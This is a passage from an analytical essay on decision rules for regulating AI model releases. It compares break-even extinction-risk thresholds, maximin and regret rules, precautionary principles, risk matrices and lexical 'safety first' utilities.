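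Consent matters more because one release exposes everyone to the same risk, while the break-even risk varies from person to person. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch. At a 3% discount rate, his simple model gives a break-even risk of about 87% for someone who expects to live five more years and 34% for someone who expects to live 60 more. Averaging these figures would not show whether the younger person had consented to the risk.

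Some people do state the most risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to give a limit, but warns against applying one separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

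### Pricing a general-purpose model

Jones and Bostrom simplify the calculation by considering one catastrophe and one or two benefits, and by treating AI as a single technology to adopt or refuse. But a regulator has to decide about a particular model, which may add only a little to the benefits and risks of models already in use.

Kaivanto doubts that either error can be given a numeric cost for a general-purpose model, partly because its users vary so widely. A careless user may misuse the model by accident, and a malicious one may combine it with other tools or take over somebody else's account. The costs also depend on which restriction the regulator would impose instead of allowing full release, since each has its own side effects.

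Regulators can learn about the harms of a narrower product by testing it in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial limited in time and scale. The UK's medicines regulator runs one for AI medical devices, where it knows roughly who will use each product and for what. Kaivanto thinks this approach doesn't work for general-purpose models because their uses are too open-ended. That is a strong objection to calculating a precise total for a model's harms, but regulators don't always need one. If a single well-understood harm outweighs every plausible benefit, they can reject the model without estimating the other harms.

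### Comparing the thresholds

The table applies each break-even risk to the running example, where higher scores count against release. The original figures apply to different decisions, such as adopting AI at all or launching superintelligence now, so the table only compares how strict they are.

| Source and case | Break-even risk | Release threshold | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, as reported by Häggström | 2% | 1.35 | Personal judgement that AI may prevent other disasters |
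| Jones, infinite consumption, γ = 3 | 2.6% | 1.48 | Extra consumption loses value very quickly |
| Jones, infinite consumption, γ = 2, less discounting | 3.1% | 1.57 | The future counts for more |
| Jones, infinite consumption, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 2.02 | Utility has an upper limit |
| Jones, same, with the death rate halved | 30% | 2.88 | Longer lives count as well as wealth |
| Bostrom, 20 extra years | 33% | 2.95 | Only existing people count, and ageing continues |
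| Bostrom, 1,360 extra years, 3% discounting | 44% | 3.18 | Distant years count for less |
| Jones, death rate halved, less discounting | 91% | 4.47 | Many future people also live longer |
| Bostrom, 1,360 extra years, no discounting | 97% | 5.06 | Only existing people's life expectancy counts |
| Jones, infinite consumption, γ of 1 or less | 100% | None: release everything | Utility has no upper limit |

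Even the strictest of these thresholds would release about a quarter of the harmful systems, and the most permissive finite threshold would release 99.9% of them. Using the strictest threshold is equivalent to treating a false release as 49 times as bad as a false rejection, far below the ratios of 1,000 and 1,000,000 considered earlier.

These estimates differ too much for a regulator to take a release threshold from any one model. But most of the disagreement would remain if the regulator gave up numeric utilities. A regulator whose only aim is to minimise the chance of extinction has decided that no number of longer lives can justify any increase in that chance. One who follows the wishes of people alive today has decided that future generations matter only as much as those people want them to. These are moral choices, and the models at least let the regulator see how much the result depends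 on each.

The choice of γ is different, because a rule that never compares wealth with survival doesn't need it, so using numeric estimates adds a source of disagreement that such a rule avoids. Jones finds the 100% result's conclusion about extinction unacceptable and treats that as a reason to doubt the utility function that led to it. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable may therefore also disagree about which utility function to use, and the calculation can't settle that disagreement.

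How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the estimated risk. If everyone agreed the risk was 1%, every threshold in the table would allow release. At 20%, four of the ten would forbid it. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, where the choice of threshold often determines whether release is allowed.

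## What a ranking without numbers can decide

A regulator who distrusts every numeric estimate can still use an ordinal ranking of outcomes to settle some choices, but not to set a release threshold. Most people can agree that a catastrophe is the worst outcome, that rejecting the system is better, and that a successful release is best.

### Why the ranking fits every threshold

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can give catastrophe a utility of 0 and a successful release a utility of 1. Rejection then has some utility *v* in between. (To keep things simple, rejection has the same value whether or not the system was harmful.) If *p* is the probability that release ends in catastrophe, the expected utilities are:

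Release: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

Reject: *v*

Release is better when *p* is less than 1 − *v*. But the ranking only requires *v* to lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold 1 − *v* can also be anything between 0 and 1. Someone who would release at a 60% risk of catastrophe can therefore rank the three outcomes in the same order as someone who would refuse at a one-in-a-million risk.

The same algebra can convert a risk limit into a value of *v*. A regulator who refuses any risk above 1 in 10,000 is acting as if *v* were 0.9999. Catastrophe is then 0.9999 units worse than rejection and a successful release is 0.0001 units better, so the limit implies that the loss from catastrophe is 9,999 times the gain from release. In the running example, this limit puts the release threshold at −1.31, where the regulator rejects about 90% of safe systems and releases about one in 2,100 harmful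 systems.

The regulator may never have thought about this ratio. It may have taken the limit of 1 in 10,000 from another industry, or chosen it because it was the smallest risk that the available tests could detect. The ratio then describes the regulator's choices, not the reasons for them, but it can still be used to check whether those choices are consistent. If the regulator allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 for a second system with the same benefit and the same possible catastrophe, the ratio falls to 999, and the difference needs an explanation.

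### The continuity axiom

All of this assumes that a suitable *v* exists, which follows from the continuity axiom. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, then under the axiom some gamble between A and C, with a probability of A strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good as getting B for certain. When A is a successful release, B is rejection and C is catastrophe, that probability is *v*. The axiom guarantees a threshold above zero but doesn't determine its value.

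Someone who thinks that no benefit justifies any chance of catastrophe can't choose a value for *v*. If they choose 0.999999, they have to release whenever the risk is below one in a million. If they choose 1, they have to be indifferent between rejecting a system and releasing one that is certain to be safe, though they would prefer the safe release. A single number for each outcome can't represent their preferences, even if those preferences are orderly. Dropping the axiom leads to lexical utilities, which score catastrophe separately from everything else.

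Everyday behaviour gives the axiom some support. People drive across town to save a few dollars, even though driving carries a small chance of death. But this is weak evidence about releasing AI, because a driver mostly risks their own life, and people may accept risks to themselves that they would not accept for everyone.

### What probabilities add

A ranking can settle more choices when the probabilities are known. One option has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of the ranking or better, and a higher chance for at least one level. The dominant option has the higher expected utility whatever numbers we give the outcomes, as long as better outcomes get higher numbers. If neither option dominates and their probabilities differ, which one has the higher expected utility depends on the numbers we choose.

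Suppose that a developer in the running example has two candidates, which score 0 and 2, and can release only one.

| Option | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of a successful release |
|---|---|---|
| Release the candidate that scores 0 | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| Release the candidate that scores 2 | 93% | 93% |
| Reject both | 100% | 0% |

Releasing the candidate that scores 0 dominates releasing the other one, so the developer can choose between them without numeric utilities. But releasing a system, whatever its score, doesn't dominate rejecting it, because rejection is better at avoiding catastrophe and worse at delivering the benefit. If rejection is riskless, the developer can therefore use a ranking to choose which system to release, but not to decide whether to release it.

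That changes if rejection also carries some risk. Release dominates whenever it is no more likely than rejection to end in catastrophe. In the earlier case where rejecting a safe system adds a one-in-10,000 chance of the same catastrophe, release dominates at any score up to −1.31. The release threshold levelled off in that case as the assumed cost grew because, below that score, release is the better choice at every finite cost. Above it, the developer still has to decide how much extra risk to accept for the benefit.

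### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes the probabilities are missing too. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes cases of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where regulators can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely any of them is.

The best-known rule for these cases is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, maximin needs only an ordinal ranking of outcomes. If release can end in catastrophe and rejection can't, a regulator who follows maximin always rejects. In the running example, the regulator rejects both a candidate that scores −3, which has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being harmful, and one that scores 3, which has a 36% chance. Assigning catastrophe an infinite cost leads to the same corner solution, but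 maximin doesn't require assigning it any cost.

If rejection can end in the same catastrophe, the two worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin can't separate the options. A refinement called *leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Consider Hobson's assumption that a safe AI would protect the world from later harmful ones, and suppose that a harmful one is sure to follow if nobody releases the safe one:

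| | The system is harmful | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Catastrophe | The benefit arrives |
| Reject | No damage | A later system causes a catastrophe |

Both options have catastrophe as their worst outcome. Release has the better remaining outcome, so leximin favours release. Suppose an analyst then splits the first column in two, one for systems that would enable cyberattacks and one for systems that would help make biological weapons. Release now has two catastrophes in its row and rejection has only one, so leximin favours rejection, although nothing about the systems has changed.

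In 1972, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that a rule for choosing under complete ignorance of the probabilities can consider only the best and worst outcome of each option if it meets four conditions. Relabelling the options or the states of the world must make no difference. Merging states must also make no difference if each option has the same outcome in all of them. The rule must respect dominance, and it must stay consistent when options are removed.

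Leximin fails their test, as the split column shows. Maximin passes, but so does *maximax*, which picks the option with the best possible outcome and would mean releasing every system. A regulator could compromise by weighing the best outcome against the worst, but choosing the weights means deciding how much better or worse each outcome is. Sunstein calls the formal work on this question inconclusive and thinks it leaves maximin as one candidate for a rational rule.

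### Why regret needs numbers

*Minimax regret* is another rule that works without probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Its supporters Chisholm and Clarke like that it gives some weight to lost benefits, which maximin ignores.

But regrets are differences between utilities, so a ranking isn't enough to calculate them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would help. The chemical might be the only thing that can save the lake, or the lake might recover without it, or die even with it. The death of the lake has a utility of −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water has a utility of −5.

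If people do nothing and the chemical would have saved the lake, their regret is 12 − 5 = 7. If they add the chemical and it makes no difference to the lake, their regret is 5. Minimax regret therefore favours adding it. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals, at −17. Hansson considers doing nothing the more precautionary choice.

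If the harm to animals is −7 instead of −5, the outcomes stay in the same order. But the two regrets become 5 and 7, so doing nothing is the minimax regret choice.

On the scale from 0 to 1, the regret from a false release is *v* and the regret from a false rejection is 1 − *v*. Someone using minimax regret will therefore release every system if *v* is below one half and reject every system if it is above. If they think a catastrophe is much worse than a lost benefit, they will reject every system, as they would under maximin.

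### When maximin is a sensible precaution

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends it as a precautionary principle for cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out have unacceptable possible outcomes.
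4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, it makes sense to choose the second.

The condition about gains is hard to state with a ranking alone. Caring little about the extra gain from a successful release means that *v* is close to 1, which is a claim about distances between outcomes. Sunstein similarly compares an option that could bring 10 or −5 with one that could bring 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, but this choice is only attractive if the step from −5 to −6 matters a lot, for instance because lives depend on it. Sunstein concludes that regulators need at least a rough idea of how much worse each outcome is, and thinks they often have one.

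A common complaint about maximin is that it gives up large gains to make the worst case slightly better. The economist David Kelsey replied that "large" and "small" have no meaning for someone who can only rank outcomes. This protects maximin from the complaint, but it also means that person can't check whether Gardiner's condition holds.

Whether AI meets the condition is disputed. Sunstein objects that removing AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones and Bostrom both build their models around such gains. Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as a claim that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. A regulator who accepts that reading doesn't need to measure the gains, but must give up the continuity axiom.

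Sunstein adds a practical objection. A society that follows maximin may spend everything on the many hazards that could be catastrophic with unknown probability, and have nothing left for the many others that are extremely bad and up to 90% likely. In an earlier paper, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under some conditions. But Sunstein rejects the popular charge that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because that charge assumes the probabilities are known. When a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI.

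A regulator could also focus on bad outcomes for reasons other than missing probabilities. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear, from risk-avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. The difference matters for release decisions because better tests would make the probabilities clearer. A regulator who was cautious only because they were unclear should then relax, but a risk-avoidant regulator need not.

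### Steel's version and the problem of paralysis

Gardiner's conditions apply only when reliable probabilities are missing, but a regulator often has some evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more flexible version of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel starts by requiring that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. A usable rule then specifies a harm, a standard of evidence, and a precaution to take when the evidence for that harm meets the standard. The precaution must also be *consistent*, meaning that the same rule doesn't forbid it, and *efficient*, meaning that no consistent precaution with a smaller burden would do.

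The consistency requirement is meant to address a well-known objection. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that there are risks on all sides, so taking precautions against all of them would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". For example, a rule against any conceivable chance of catastrophe would forbid a regulator from either releasing or rejecting a defensive AI system.

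Steel would raise the standard of evidence until the rule no longer forbids the precaution it recommends. For example, the regulator could act only on a catastrophe that experts can trace through a specific, tested mechanism. If researchers have shown that the system can help people make a biological weapon, and the danger from rejecting it is only a guess, the rule forbids release and allows rejection. But if the evidence for both dangers is equally good, raising the standard doesn't help, and the regulator has to compare the two risks directly.

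Steel's procedure begins with choosing a safety target and counting any failure to meet it as the harm. This is a sensible way to organise a decision, but people who disagree about how much safety is worth will choose different targets. Steel's historical case for precaution doesn't resolve that disagreement. Steel finds that regulators have often responded too late to serious harms, while supposed cases of excessive precaution were mostly mild, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is a good reason to correct a bias towards delay, but a weaker reason to ban a major technology, because a ban could do far more harm than a label.

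### Peterson's inconsistency result

Peterson (2007) makes a more fundamental objection in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*. Peterson proves that even a very weak precautionary condition is inconsistent with three general principles of rational choice taken together. Under this condition, if two options could have equally bad fatal outcomes, we should prefer the option less likely to have one.

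Under *Dominance*, one option ranks above another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one. *Total order* requires a complete and consistent ranking of the options. The third principle, *Archimedes*, is the main source of difficulty. It requires that when a good non-fatal outcome is replaced by a less good one, some reduction in the chance of the fatal outcome would exactly offset the loss.

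A filter might make a model less useful but also less likely to cause a catastrophe. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would make the filtered and unfiltered models equally good. Under the precautionary condition, the filtered model is better after any reduction, however small, so a ranking can't satisfy both conditions.

The Archimedes condition plays the same role here as the continuity axiom. Peterson considers the three general principles more fundamental, so he rejects the precautionary principle. But the proof shows only that the four conditions can't all hold. Someone who thinks nothing can compensate for a catastrophe already rejects Archimedes, so the proof gives them no new reason to give up precaution.

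Alan Randall replies differently to Peterson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least some idea of their relative likelihood, whereas precaution is meant for cases where people lack these. This reply is less helpful for release decisions, because tests often show which of two systems is more likely to be dangerous.

Peterson still accepts precaution as a guide to what to believe in a risk assessment, because false alarms usually do less harm than missed dangers. Peterson's example is a 2006 drug trial in London, in which six volunteers received a new antibody at almost the same time and became critically ill. If the researchers had expected danger, they might not have given everyone the antibody at once.

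Changing the beliefs doesn't avoid the problem of exchange rates, however. If a regulator in the running example assumes that 10% of candidates are harmful when the true figure is 1%, the release threshold shifts as much as it would if a false release were treated as 11 times as bad. The regulator still has to decide how much to exaggerate the danger, and the exaggerated figure will be wrong for any other purpose.

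### Multiplying ranks in a risk matrix

Many organisations try to turn rankings into decisions with a *risk matrix*. They rate each hazard's likelihood and severity on ordinal scales, often from 1 to 5, then look up a priority in a grid or multiply the two ratings. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that these numbers are only labels for categories, so multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying "high" by "moderate".

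For example, suppose an AI system might cause a catastrophe (severity 5, likelihood 1) and also has a recurring minor fault (severity 2, likelihood 4). Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 5 for the catastrophe and 8 for the minor fault, so the minor fault gets priority. But an organisation could just as well number the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which Krisper lists as another possible scheme. The products are then 16 and 8, so the catastrophe gets priority, even though the order of the severity levels is the same.

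Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. In an example Krisper takes from Cox, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible and a ten-pound spill as more serious. The weekly leak therefore gets the higher priority, although the other leak spills 52.5 pounds a week.

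These mistakes are most likely when severe hazards are rare and frequent ones are mild. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument with a grid of four cells. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that each counts as high above 0.5, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is high on only one scale, so the grid rates it as medium, and its expected harm is 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it as low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

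Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a matrix on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. The reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections taken from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the flaw is real but had limited practical effect in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

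Their data also showed that the largest risk in the "low" category was 1,000 times the smallest, a problem that matters more for AI. Similarly, a matrix with "catastrophic" as its top severity level gives the same rating to a disaster that kills thousands and to human extinction. An organisation can add numeric limits to the categories, such as the example severity band of 1 to 10 fatalities in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Multiplying likelihood by severity then gives a rough estimate of expected deaths, but only because the organisation has gone back to using numbers.

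### Working with uncertain orderings

Even people who agree that extinction is worse than rejection can disagree about how to rank extinction against a future in which everyone survives but suffers. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not use a single complete ranking.

Eckersley starts from a set of theorems about the value of different populations. Each theorem shows that several principles most people find plausible together require outcome A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so no complete ranking can satisfy all the principles.

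One way out is a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two pairs in the circle have to stay unranked, because ranking any two of them also ranks the third. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, which contradicts the remaining principle.

Another response to the circle is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle in the circle, so with *n* principles, the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. For at least one principle, that probability must be at least 1/*n*, or at least one third in the circle of three outcomes.

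Eckersley suggests taking the action most likely to be best if its probability beats the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise asking for human supervision. This is a reasonable way to handle doubts about values, but it can be dangerous when the doubt is about a catastrophe. In the running example, a system that scores 2 has a 93% chance of being safe, so releasing it is 93% likely to turn out better than rejecting it. With any margin below 86 percentage points, the rule would release this system no matter how bad the catastrophe. Keeping the risk below 1 in 10,000 would require a margin of 99.98 points, so choosing the margin amounts to choosing *v*.

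A partial order is more useful here, because regulators who can't agree on exactly how much worse a false release is than a false rejection may still agree on a range. Suppose they all think a false release is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as bad. They can then agree to release any system that scores below −3.61 and reject any that scores above −0.16. This lets them decide on 56% of safe systems and more than 98% of harmful ones, and they reject nearly all of those harmful systems.

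The regulators disagree about the other 44% of safe systems. Eckersley lists several things an agent can do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action. In a release decision, doing nothing has the same result as rejection until someone decides otherwise. A developer can ask a regulator to decide, but a regulator may have nobody else to ask.

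## Ranking catastrophe before every other consideration

Someone who refuses to trade any risk of catastrophe for a benefit can still use a lexical ranking to choose among options that all carry some risk. They compare the options' probabilities of catastrophe first and consider benefits only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, putting "azure" before "babble" because *a* comes before *b*, whatever letters follow.

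Suppose a developer can release a system to everyone now, release it in stages, or hold it back. Holding it back also carries some risk, because other developers will act anyway. Benefits are on a scale where a safe, immediate release is worth 1.

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Benefit if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Staged release | 1 in 20,000 | 0.9 |
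| Hold | 1 in 25,000 | 0 |

Under a lexical ranking, the developer holds the system because holding has the lowest risk of catastrophe. The benefits of release could be a million times larger without changing the choice, because they matter only when the risks are tied. If a staged release had the same 1 in 25,000 risk as holding, the developer would choose the staged release.

### Hausner's theorem

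This way of choosing is closer to ordinary expected utility theory than it looks. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the four assumptions behind the standard theory:

1. *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
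3. *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
4. *Continuity*, as described earlier: any outcome between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of the two.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of a single number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, the other three conditions still lead to expected utility, but each outcome gets a list of numbers, called a vector. To evaluate a gamble, we average each entry separately. To compare two gambles, we find the first entry where their averages differ and prefer the gamble with the higher number, regardless of the later entries.

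In the release example, a safe release could have the vector (0, 1), a safe hold (0, 0) and a catastrophe (−1, 0). Averaging gives:

Release now: (−0.0001, 0.9999)

Staged release: (−0.00005, 0.899955)

Hold: (−0.00004, 0)

Holding has the highest number in the top entry, so the comparison stops there.

Hausner's theorem shows that ranking catastrophe first need not be incoherent. Such a ranking can satisfy three of the four standard conditions, and it avoids Peterson's inconsistency proof by violating the fourth, the Archimedean condition. But the theorem gives no reason to reject that condition, so someone who thinks a small enough risk of catastrophe is worth taking has no reason to change their mind.

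*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) derives the hierarchy by sorting the gaps between outcomes into classes, whose order determines the order of the entries. For the developer, the gap between a hold and a safe release belongs to a lower class than the gap between a hold and a catastrophe, because no chance of a safe release, however high, makes up for any chance of a catastrophe.

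We can also write the whole list as one number if we allow infinitely small numbers. Let ε be positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Releasing now is then worth −0.0001 + 0.9999ε and holding is worth −0.00004. Holding is worth more because every ordinary multiple of ε is smaller than the 0.00006 difference between the ordinary parts. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a much more general result. They build their numbers from sums of powers of ε, where each higher power can represent a lower-priority consideration. These numbers can represent any complete preferences that are coherent, which roughly means that nobody could use a series of exchanges to exploit the preferences and leave the person worse off.

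### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs or what each one represents. Shakerinava and colleagues answer both questions when one outcome is infinitely worse than the rest. Their *Safety First* axiom requires that any gamble with a nonzero chance of this outcome be worse than any gamble without it.

The axiom that ranks catastrophe first conflicts with continuity, which requires some chance of catastrophe at which releasing the system and safely holding it back are equally good. No such chance exists, because releasing is worse if the chance is above zero and better if it is exactly zero.

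Shakerinava and colleagues therefore assume continuity only among safe outcomes. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all gambles, and assume that at least two safe outcomes differ in value. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet these assumptions must compare gambles first by the probability of safety and, if that is equal, by expected utility given safety.

Safety First applies directly only when one gamble is completely safe, but together with independence it also ranks gambles that are all dangerous. Suppose that option A has a 10% chance of catastrophe and option B has a 20% chance. Independence lets us ignore whatever two gambles have in common, which here is a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the other 90% of cases, A is safe but B still has a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe. By Safety First, A is better, even if B would bring far greater benefits.

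In the theorem's vectors, the lower entry is the probability of safety times the expected utility given safety. Multiplying by that probability doesn't change the ranking, because the lower entry matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal. The catastrophe's lower entry is arbitrary. Replacing the 0 in (−1, 0) with a billion or minus a billion would leave every comparison unchanged, so nobody has to agree on a figure for it.

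Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had already proved the counterpart of this result for outcomes so good that the slightest chance of one beats any gamble without it. Herzberg's version allows several levels of outcomes, each infinitely more valuable than the one below. Suggested applications include Pascal's wager and military strategy, where a commander might risk nearly everything to win the war and risk all supplies to conserve manpower.

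### Decisions made in sequence

Developers usually make several decisions about a system. Shakerinava and colleagues extend their theorem to sequences of decisions and illustrate it with an agent that makes four moves on a small diagram. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome, and grey states give rewards. From the green state, the agent goes left because that is safer, even though it could reach a high reward by going right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the larger total reward. The agent has to track both the probability of safety and the expected reward, since neither alone would produce both choices.

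The extension assumes that preferences about the future do not depend on the past. Combined with Safety First, this implies that rewards collected before a catastrophe have no value. If an AI system cures several diseases during a trial and then causes a catastrophe, the sequence is no better than an immediate catastrophe. That seems reasonable if the trial lasts a few weeks, but hard to accept if the catastrophe comes a century later.

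### How a lexical rule differs from a constraint

A more common way to protect safety is to set a constraint, which means maximising benefit while keeping risk below a fixed limit. Another is to subtract a penalty for risk from the benefit. Shakerinava and colleagues compare both with a lexical rule in a task where an agent must reach a target and an unsafe region lies in the way. Under the lexical rule, the agent takes the longer path around the region. With a penalty, it takes a shorter path through part of the region, because the time saved outweighs the penalty for the extra risk. With a constraint, it may take either path, depending on the limit, and a limit of zero leads to the same path as the lexical rule.

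That last agreement depends on the existence of a riskless path. The developer in the release example has no riskless option, so the two rules come apart:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Risk of at most 1 in 10,000 | Release now |
| Risk of at most 1 in 20,000 | Stage |
| Risk of at most 1 in 25,000 | Hold |
| Risk of zero | No option is allowed |
| Penalty for a catastrophe below about 2,000 | Release now |
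| Penalty between about 2,000 and 90,000 | Stage |
| Penalty above about 90,000 | Hold |
| Lexical ranking | Hold |

Constraints can also lead to strange plans. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the release can't be staged, and the developer limits the overall risk to 1 in 20,000. Releasing the system breaks the limit, and holding it leaves some of the allowed risk unused. The best plan under the limit is to flip a coin and release the system only on heads, which makes the overall risk exactly 1 in 20,000. But if the coin lands heads, releasing the system carries the full 1 in 10,000 risk, which the same limit would forbid if the developer applied it again.

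This happens because constraints violate independence as well as continuity. In constrained problems, the best policy may need to act at random, and it may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexical problem with finitely many states always has a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting point. In the release example, a developer with a lexical ranking has no reason to randomise, because mixing some chance of release into a hold only adds risk. Their proof assumes that every entry, including safety, counts for less the later it comes, so it doesn't directly cover a developer who cares equally about a catastrophe this year and one in ten years. For a fixed number of decisions, though, we can get the same result by working backwards from the last one.

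The penalties in the table also show that a finite penalty can lead to the same choice as a lexical ranking. For these three options, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than about 90,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of immediate release will hold the system. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may be enough for a specific task in a known environment, and that cases where people truly can't trade one objective for another may be uncommon.

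### A lexical precautionary principle

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches used lexical utilities in 2021 to turn the precautionary principle into a decision rule. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, describe how it works:

1. Give each outcome a catastrophe score of −1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't.
2. Give each outcome an ordinary utility as well.
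3. Calculate the expected catastrophe score of each option, and choose the option with the highest score.
4. If several options tie, choose the one among them with the highest expected ordinary utility.

The expected catastrophe score is the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign, so this procedure matches the theorem from *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Shakerinava and colleagues derived their rule from axioms, while Bartha and DesRoches wanted a formula that fits how people use the precautionary principle.

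Under this approach, precaution follows from maximising expected utility once someone has marked certain outcomes as catastrophic, so it isn't a separate principle that competes with expected utility. If no available option can lead to a catastrophe, every catastrophe score is 0 and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility maximisation. A regulator could therefore use the same rule for a spam filter and for a model that might help people make biological weapons.

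Bartha and DesRoches also defend the rule on practical grounds, for people who doubt that any harm is too great to be given a finite cost. Sometimes the probabilities and utilities are too unclear to do a standard calculation, or even to tell whether continuity holds. People's preferences may also be discontinuous within the range of risks and benefits they realistically face. The release example supports this defence, because regulators who all put the cost of catastrophe above 90,000 can agree to hold the system without agreeing on the exact figure.

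How well ranking catastrophe first works depends on the gap between the risks. If a staged release had a risk of 1 in 24,999 instead of 1 in 20,000, the cost assigned to the catastrophe would have to exceed about 560 million before an expected utility calculation favoured holding. The lexical rule would favour holding even if the cost were lower.

### The numbers the rule still needs

The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require a numeric cost for the catastrophe. It still requires a harm threshold to decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, and Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne leave that judgement to the people making the decision.

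The rule also always requires information about probabilities. Bartha and DesRoches argue that these don't have to be precise. If one option is riskless, it is enough to know that the others aren't, and the rule can be extended to imprecise probabilities. But when every option carries some risk, the decision-maker has to know which carries the least. In the release example, the risks of staging and holding differ by only 1 in 100,000. An error of that size in either estimate could reverse the choice, and the benchmarks that Kaur examined cannot detect differences nearly that small.

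Under this rule, numeric utilities are needed only to choose between options with the same probability of catastrophe, and only for outcomes that aren't catastrophic. For example, a developer choosing between two prices for the same system, neither of which affects the risk, would compare revenue and users' benefits. Economists have the most experience measuring these quantities, so the rule requires utilities only where they are easiest to find.

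### When there are several catastrophes

A harm threshold puts every catastrophe in the same category, so Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add further levels to the list for people who want to distinguish between catastrophes. They discuss a proposal by the former French president Nicolas Sarkozy to detain, as a precaution, people whom the intelligence services considered dangerous. Someone who ranks preventing terrorist attacks first might support this, while someone who ranks avoiding imprisonment without conviction first would oppose it. A third person might place both harms on the same level and trade them off against each other. The model can represent all three views but doesn't establish which one is right.

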